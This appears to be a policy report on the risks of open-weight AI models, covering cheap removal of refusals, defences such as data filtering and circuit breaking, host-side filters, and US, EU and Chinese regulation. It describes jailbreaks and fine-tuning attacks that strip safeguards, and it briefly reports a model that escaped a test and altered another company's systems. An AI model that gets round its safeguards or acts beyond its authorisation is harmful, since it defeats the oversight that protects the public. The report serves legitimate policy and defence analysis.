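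Removing refusals is also cheap. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorists' use of AI from the CTC at West Point, cites researchers who spent less than $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent. GLM-5.3 has about ten times as many parameters, and the House committees estimated that removing its refusals would cost a few thousand dollars. The work gets harder as models grow, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. But most users don't have to do it themselves, because copies with the refusals removed circulate on the same websites as the originals. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, two such copies complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the terrorism-related requests.

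### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material so that the model can't use what it has learned. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal signals to provoke unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to avoid it.

The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. But *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a standard set of attacks for testing them, cites evidence that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. Inventors choose their own attacks and measures of success, so they can easily miss an attack that works. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight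 AI systems* is more pessimistic, warning that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

Even harmless fine-tuning can remove these defences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard without meaning to.

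### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, which should take much more work than unlocking knowledge it already has.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained two or more of them. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer and passed. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

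The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the data. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand.

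That much fine-tuning is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore stop someone who can download a stripped model but can't assemble specialist training material, though it would do much less to stop a government laboratory.

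A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This weakness is serious in agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might also explain the passage or combine it with others.

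Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how filtering works as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but not at most others, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost ability. The computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost rose another thousandfold in much larger models, it would still be below $80,000, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford. The data needed is also mostly public in this field, so collecting it would be less of an obstacle.

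In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At about 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. The advantage was twentyfold at this size but only threefold in their smallest model, so suppression may work better in larger models.

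But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, although the figures aren't directly comparable. A model probably relearns to predict medical text before it can answer difficult questions about medicine.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. For example, a model can't deduce the result of a particular experiment on a particular virus from general biology. Maiwald and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they removed data on only some families of viruses, their models did worse mainly on those families.

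Filtering training data works less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Even in biology, harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter also made their models worse at biology questions, and suppression usually made them worse still. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, addresses part of this problem by removing only the unwanted passages from otherwise useful documents. But no filter can keep general laboratory knowledge available to a vaccine researcher while withholding it from someone making a weapon.

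Hacking depends even more on general skill. A programmer who can repair a security flaw understands how the program goes wrong, and an attacker needs much of the same knowledge. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that finds flaws, because the model would still learn to read code.

Models also learn these skills through practice, which gives developers no documents to filter out. GLM-5.3 improved entirely through post-training, which included such practice. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber abilities grew "faster than we expected" as the company expanded this training.

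According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately used training exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but didn't intend its ability to build exploits to grow so much. Leaving out some of those exercises would probably have slowed that growth. Only a comparison with a model trained without them could show by how much, and how much ordinary programming skill would be lost.

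### What Z.ai's two-week delay achieved

A developer whose safeguards won't survive release can still choose when to release the weights and who gets access first. Z.ai did both with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks in August 2026. Meanwhile, customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service, but only vetted security partners could use its most sensitive exploit features, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

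For those two weeks, Z.ai had the same controls as a closed developer. It could watch for misuse, ban accounts and correct weaknesses that its partners found. It could also warn software maintainers about flaws before attackers had the weights. On the day it announced the model, it opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

Two weeks is very little time to repair the flaws, though. At the repair rates in the earlier example, 10 and 40 per cent a month, defenders would fix only about 5 or 23 per cent of them. The extra work on refusals evidently didn't make those robust either, since Anthropic's researchers got past them in most of their attempts in September. The German technology site KIberblick concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay.

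Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Z.ai could take down the file to slow its spread, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

A longer delay would give defenders more time. It could also have some benefit for the developer, because no other host can sell the model at a lower price until the weights are public. But a developer that waits too long may lose users to a rival that has already published its weights.

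### Testing and licence terms

A delay also allows outsiders to test a model while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. UK AISI considers full-access audits and filtering the training data the two most important safeguards for open-weight models. Testers with full access can modify the model as an attacker would, so they learn what it could do without its refusals.

The government tests of the strongest Chinese models fell short of this. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights on schedule. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out and didn't test a version without refusals.

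Licence terms can restrict use after release, but only by companies that have reason to obey them. The GLM-5.3 licence requires some companies that sell access to models to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially. KIberblick reports that the requirement applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months, including affiliates. The clause could make the largest cloud companies add safeguards, but smaller hosts are exempt, and a criminal running a private copy would ignore it. Z.ai decides what the review involves, so it could use the clause to hold back a large competitor. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard open-source licence without this condition.

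### Why would a developer weaken its own model?

A developer that removes a dangerous ability from a model bears the cost, though most of the benefit goes to the public. For weapons-related biology, that cost may be small because the computing is cheap and few customers need the missing knowledge. A developer might accept it to avoid blame for a disaster or to discourage governments from restricting open-weight models.

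A developer would give up much more by weakening a model's hacking skills. Customers want models that can find and repair flaws, and Z.ai advertises this skill as a benefit to defenders. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek, called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable". A company under that much financial pressure is unlikely to weaken one of its best selling points unless its rivals must do the same.

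Some developers have nevertheless kept dangerous data out of the training of models they published. The clearest examples are specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins, which made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. But Maiwald and colleagues report that other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it on the missing genomes.

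Among makers of general-purpose models, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported work on filtering harmful content from training data, but they haven't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it works. Neither UK AISI nor Maiwald and colleagues name a Chinese developer among their examples, although Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. CTC at West Point says almost nobody seems to be funding large-scale work on refusals that users can't remove.

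One developer's restraint also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model without the filter.

A newer method could give developers a commercial reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the models they publish. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its knowledge of a subject is confined to a part that can be removed. A developer could publish the model without that part and sell vetted users access to the complete version on its own servers. It would then earn money from the knowledge it withheld, much as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. The researchers have tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3.

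## Can the companies that host open-weight models enforce limits?

Developers can't make safeguards last once they publish a model's weights, but a host can put its own safeguards around the model. These would reach most users of the largest open-weight models, because few people own the hardware to run models that size. So far, the big hosts' published terms contain few limits aimed at hacking or dangerous biology. And GLM-5.3, which is skilled at building exploits, is probably small enough to run without a host on a pair of desktop computers.

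### Where do people run open-weight models?

Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. At half a byte each they would take up 1.39 terabytes, but Moonshot AI stores some parts more precisely, so the file is 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only about 103 billion parameters for each token, less than 4 per cent of them, but the next token may need different ones, so the machine has to keep them all in memory.

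Moonshot AI's K3 fits on a server with eight MI355X chips, according to their maker, AMD (2026). Each chip holds 205 gigabytes of the model's weights, and a conversation of the maximum length, a million tokens, adds about 15 more, leaving room to spare in the chip's 309 gigabytes of memory. The instructions for running K3 with vLLM, a program for serving models, list eight top-end chips as the minimum and several machines for heavy traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

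Few people own such a server, but many could afford to rent one briefly. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented chips, offers Moonshot AI's model on eight Nvidia B300s. At an assumed price of $5 an hour per chip, the server would cost about $29,000 a month, which is expensive for a small permanent service. A weekend would cost less than $2,000, so someone who wanted to do one job in private could do it fairly cheaply.

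Nobody appears to have published what share of open-weight use goes through hosts. The nearest figure comes from Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 engineers in which 45 per cent had bought a service to run their models and 23 per cent had built their own. But the question also covered closed models, which engineers can only buy, so the ratio of buyers to builders is probably lower than two to one for open-weight models.

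Hosts handle a great deal of traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites two of the largest, Together AI and Fireworks, which say they process more than 400 trillion tokens a month and 40 trillion a day, respectively. Their combined total is about 370 trillion a week, compared with 58 trillion for all models on OpenRouter in one week in late July. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting. One reason may be that hosts take over most of the work of deployment, scaling and maintenance, which SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* lists among the most common difficulties with open models in a survey of 1,494 developers.

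Hosts probably handle nearly all use of a model as large as K3. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own infrastructure. Private use of models that fit on a laptop could be very large, and it leaves no central record.

### What can a host do?

A host receives every request, just as a closed developer does, so it can use the same kinds of limit. It can start with a ready-made classifier. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a free one with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. Most classifiers learn a fixed list of harmful categories, and changing the list means retraining them. With Shieldstral, the host writes each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this request ask for working attack code?" The classifier reads the question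 and the customer's text, and gives a raw score to each of the two possible answers. The probability of a yes is

e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw score for yes is 2 points higher than for no, the probability of yes is 88 per cent. The host chooses the probability above which it blocks a request.

Using Shieldstral to ask one question about everything K3 reads and writes would add roughly 3 per cent to the computing, since Shieldstral has about 3 per cent as many parameters as K3 uses for each token. Asking ten separate questions could add 30 per cent. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size on general tests of text and image moderation, but recognising a dangerous question from an expert in virology is much harder.

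Even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A host that blocked every flagged request would annoy many customers to stop a few criminals. It would do better to use the flags to choose which accounts to examine, which requires it to keep records and know who its customers are.

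A filter outside the model has a big advantage over a trained refusal because it still works after a customer retrains the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor or control models in use, and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model while those on the host's platform can persist. Fireworks says that more than 95 per cent of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. That kind of retraining can weaken refusals by accident.

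A host can also decline to offer a model, or the developer could make safeguards a condition of hosting it. The licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 already requires hosts above a revenue threshold to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform in this business exceeds that threshold. Moonshot could therefore demand a filter from nearly all of K3's hosts. But the published licence's only rule on use is to obey the law, and The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* describes negotiations with American clouds over money and access to data.

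### What do the big hosts do now?

The table compares two large clouds, a specialist host and a marketplace.

| Company | Published limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Default filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Customers can adjust them, and none of the four categories is hacking or biology |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Bans on deception, unlawful tracking, impersonation and harassment | Depends on AWS detecting violations |
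| Together AI | Ban on unlawful material and on encouraging crime | Customers can stop it storing their requests |
| OpenRouter | Adults only, with automatic scans of uploaded files | Customers can choose among competing hosts |

Microsoft applies default safety settings to every model in its Foundry catalogue except audio models, so an open-weight model gets a filter that its developer didn't provide. When the filter blocked a customer's legitimate requests, Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told the customer to create a custom filter with different severity levels. That advice is sensible for a business that knows its users, but a customer with bad intentions could presumably do the same.

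AWS extends its bans to other developers' models. Enforcing them is harder, as Bedrock's lack of human review for Anthropic's security programme showed.

Together AI's terms, updated in May 2026, allow it to monitor use and to suspend a customer who poses a credible risk of harm. They also let any customer switch on "Zero Data Retention", after which Together keeps requests and answers only for as long as it takes to process them. A filter could still check each request as it arrived, but Together couldn't later notice that one account had asked for ten harmless-looking parts of the same attack. It keeps technical records that it may use to look for abuse, but they exclude the text of requests and answers, and it promises not to use them in a way that identifies the customer.

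When Together's terms conflict with a model's licence, the licence prevails. Strict rules in a developer's licence would therefore bind Together's customers too, though someone would still have to enforce them.

OpenRouter mostly passes requests on to other companies that host the models. It raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 and began scanning uploaded files for malware and child abuse material, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated tracker of changes to companies' terms. Customers can tell OpenRouter to send their requests only to hosts that don't store them. This setting protects a law firm's secrets, but it also lets an attacker choose the hosts least able to investigate.

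### Can companies that rent out computers check their customers?

Someone who rents a bare server avoids all of these filters, because the server's owner supplies only the machine. The owner can still find out who the renter is, as banks must do under Know Your Customer rules to prevent money laundering. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim for the American government to require similar identity checks from companies that supply computing for advanced AI development. In a broader version, these companies would also keep records and help enforce the rules.

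The proposal works better for training models than for running them. A company that trains a frontier model rents thousands of chips for months, and the few customers who do this are easy to identify. An attacker who runs a finished model might need only eight chips for a day, and would be harder to identify.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that a cloud company can see little of what customers do on hardware it rents out. If the company runs the model itself, it can scan requests automatically and keep only those that a precise filter flags. Scanning content on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. The company could instead watch for unusual patterns of computing, such as the heavy use involved in searching code for flaws, but the paper argues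 that such use probably wouldn't stand out enough. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 support that view, since each success cost about $1,000 in computing, which an ordinary startup can easily spend in a day.

Privacy is another obstacle. The paper cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which judged customer checks by cloud companies incompatible with other regulations, including privacy rules.

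Checks would still help investigators by tying a rented server to a name, unless the attacker had stolen a customer's account.

### Would hosts compete limits away?

Hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly identical products, so they have even less room than closed developers to impose unpopular limits. Based on Demirer and colleagues' estimate of price sensitivity, a host would lose about 3 per cent of its tokens if one Shieldstral question raised its price by 3 per cent, and about a quarter if ten questions raised it by 30 per cent. It would lose more if it wrongly blocked requests.

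Some filters, however, help sell the service. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers or encourage self-harm, so Microsoft's default filters are part of what the shop is buying. The shop gains nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from building an exploit. This difference probably explains why the default filters cover offensive content but not hacking.

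For limits that protect the public, the least strict host matters most. If six of the seven hosts that first offered K3 on OpenRouter had blocked requests for exploits, an attacker could have used the seventh.

Some hosts are also outside any given government's jurisdiction. DeepSeek serves its own models from China, and the attacker who broke into South Korean banks probably used one of those models through a reseller. A reseller can hide many users behind a single account. Together forbids customers from reselling its service, but it can enforce that rule only if it detects the reselling.

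Fifteen of the twenty controls that Ansari assessed already rest on technology that a major provider runs commercially. But that readiness depends on a cooperative host and a user of low or medium ability. Ansari rated none of the controls adequate against a capable state that runs models itself.

### How long will strong models need a server?

Limits enforced by hosts become less useful as strong models fit on smaller machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year. Open-weight models of any size trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If both patterns hold, an ability would reach consumer hardware five to eight months after it first appears in an open-weight model, so hosts and hardware suppliers would have about that long to restrict it. A model as capable as Mythos Preview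 would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027, but Epoch AI's finding concerns general performance, and hacking ability may follow a different pattern.

Expensive desktop computers shorten that period further. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's compact professional desktops. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 408 gigabytes, or 204 on each machine. GLM-5.3 has roughly 700 billion parameters and would take up about 350 gigabytes at the same precision, so it should fit on the same two computers.

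Even K3 might fit if compressed. Vast.ai also lists versions that store most of the parameters in one or two bits each, which would need at least 350 or 700 gigabytes respectively. Compression this severe usually makes a model less capable, so a compressed K3 may be less dangerous than the original.

Desktop computers are also slow. If a pair of them generates 20 tokens a second, it would need at least 42 minutes to write the 50,000 tokens in the programming task priced earlier, and could finish no more than 34 such tasks a day. A host's customer can run hundreds at once. An attacker with two desktop computers would find it much harder to hit many targets in a short time, as the attacker in South Korea did.

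### Which users would hosts' limits still reach?

Limits enforced by hosts would apply to people who use an open-weight model through an app or website, including most people without technical skills. They would also apply to attackers who need to run many agents at once, unless those attackers rent servers and run the model themselves or find a host that doesn't filter. They would do little to prevent scam letters or harassing messages, because a small model on a laptop can already write them.

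This could still prevent a lot of harm. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the use that a closed model's filter blocked moved to a model 95 per cent as effective, and the filter averted 22 per cent of the harm. If hosts' limits cut that share to 50 per cent, the filter would avert 47 per cent. The 50 per cent is a guess, and it would be too optimistic if the most dangerous attackers kept their access.

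The same limits would also block defenders. Hugging Face's solution of keeping a self-hosted model ready for blocked work suits companies with their own servers. A small security firm that relies on a host would need that host to run its own trusted access programme. A host such as Together, whose terms ask customers for accurate billing details and a valid means of payment, would have to start checking what kind of work its customers do.

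## Can law put the same limit on every supplier?

A law could stop customers from escaping a safety limit by switching suppliers, but only if it applied to every supplier they could switch to. No law did that in December 2026. The American government's strongest actions that year applied to American closed models, and its main review scheme reportedly left out open-weight ones. The European Union's rules cover the most capable open-weight models, but no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

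### What a common rule does, and where it leaks

In the earlier switching example, a firm left the closed model because it gained $7,000 a month from that model with its limit and $7,700 from the open-weight one. If a law made the open-weight model's host apply the same limit, the firm's gain from the open-weight model would fall to $6,700. The firm would then stay with the closed developer, though it would still lose $1,000 of work a month to the limit.

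Even a law that covered only American developers of closed models would solve part of the problem. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected rivals at the frontier to carry on, and its closest rivals are American. Lisk's estimates also suggest that most customers who leave a closed product over price choose another closed one. But the law would do much less to stop the people a limit is meant to stop, because they can use any model that will help them.

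Economists call this kind of escape leakage and have studied it closely in carbon pricing. When one country charges its factories for emissions, some production moves to countries that don't. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled estimates from 25 studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* and found an average rate of 14 per cent, or 14 tonnes added abroad for every 100 tonnes cut at home. With a border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, the average was 6 per cent.

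For a limit on AI, the equivalent rate is the share of blocked use that moves to a substitute, multiplied by the substitute's relative effectiveness. With the earlier illustrative figures of 80 and 95 per cent, leakage is 76 per cent. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably higher than for carbon, because a steelmaker needs years to move a plant, while an attacker may need only to change a setting. Customs officers also can't stop a download, so the closest equivalent to a border adjustment would be a rule for companies inside a country that host foreign models or distribute their weights.

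### The June export directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. The block lasted until the end of June.

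Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* links the order to fears about Chinese access to Mythos and to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams often use them to understand and repair the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation of the model.

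Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models couldn't do defensive security research. Other critics warned that developers might remove abilities that defenders relied on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

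They objected that people could switch to other models. The order cut off models with unusually strict filters but left GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month, available to anyone. The same kind of order wouldn't have worked against GLM-5.2, because Z.ai couldn't switch off other people's copies.

The government continued to intervene case by case. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that in late June the government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, which officials approved one at a time. Five Democratic senators later questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic and asked for legislation with clear rules.

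### A federal review without open models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review in which developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. Classified tests of hacking ability would determine which models qualified. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

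On 4 August, White House officials went through the details of the AI review with more than ten American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. An open-weight model might still be reviewed later if its abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

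Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, even though it was voluntary. A closed developer with a four-month lead over an open-weight rival loses about a quarter of that lead by waiting the full 30 days, while the rival loses nothing.

The exemption also rewards firms for publishing their models' weights. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. This closed model got onto the internet during a security test that the testing firm had misconfigured, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt that version from the review. MacCarthy argues that the reasons for government checks on closed models also apply to open ones.

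The administration also has a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies, for which it set the first deadlines in December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord includes some open-weight developers, since Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, but none of the six companies is Chinese.

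### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3's launch in July led some American officials to suggest restricting Chinese open-weight models. They presented this partly as retaliation for alleged distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia responded with an open letter against broad restrictions on open models. According to Lawfare, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

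Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic didn't sign the letter and that David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. In his reply on 27 July, Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

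Anthropic supports three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. Only the testing rule would put the same limit on every supplier. It would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because it would be in China's interest too.

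Much depends on whether testers remove an open-weight model's refusals before testing it. If they leave the refusals in place, they learn little about the version an attacker would use. If they remove them, a model that builds exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does would probably fail any strict test. The rule would then amount to a ban on publishing weights above a certain level of ability, at least until someone invents safeguards that users can't remove. Masnick makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while seeking to ban what makes open models good.

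Amodei answers that testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods may make them safer. One such method confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. This answer is fair for biology but much less convincing for hacking, where harmful and useful skills are harder to separate.

### Rules for companies that use Chinese models

In November the House committees proposed discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. The committees also investigated whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security compares the Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later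 had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Without one, a buyer may not know that a supplier has adapted and renamed a Chinese model.

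Two days before the report came out, Reuters revealed a milder plan that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, but that it was unclear whether it was gaining support. The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb said it ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and used the Chinese ones only through American providers.

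Unlike the federal review, both proposals reach published foreign weights. They do so through legitimate customers, so they could help closed developers keep those customers. If disclosure cost the firm in the example $800 a month in lost goodwill, its gain from the open-weight model would fall from $7,700 to $6,900, and it would stay with the closed one. But neither proposal would have affected the attacker who broke into South Korean banks, and neither would require anyone to add a safeguard. An American company could comply by moving from a Chinese open-weight model to an American one with equally weak refusals.

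Congress is encouraging that kind of move. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because most of the capable ones are Chinese. This would reduce dependence on China, but it would reduce misuse only if the safeguards still worked after the models were published and attackers couldn't keep using the Chinese models.

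### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
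| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside AI companies | Government safety standards, with liability for what models do to third parties unintentionally |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such rules mostly require companies to explain the limits they have chosen, whereas the SAFE AI Act would let the government set a minimum.

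The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't mention open-weight or foreign models. A rule about release could naturally cover an American developer that publishes its model's weights, since publishing them releases the model, but the regulator would have to block the model before publication. A Chinese developer could publish from China without asking the Commerce Department. The regulator could reach that model only through American hosts, download sites or users, and only if the law gave it power over them.

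If the final law bound only American developers, it could hurt American open-weight models most. Their developers might fail the required tests because users can remove the safeguards, while a closed developer could pass by adding filters. Z.ai, which the law would not cover, could still publish a model of the same ability.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions. It would fit the Hugging Face attack well, since OpenAI never meant its models to break in. It would probably not cover a criminal's deliberate use of a model stripped of its safety limits, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

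The bill would also take effect slowly. The government would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If open-weight developers remain four to ten months behind, they would match today's best closed models well before then. The sponsors were still taking comments on an outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress would have to start again.

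### Europe's rules and China's

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a common rule. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is excused from some of the paperwork, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

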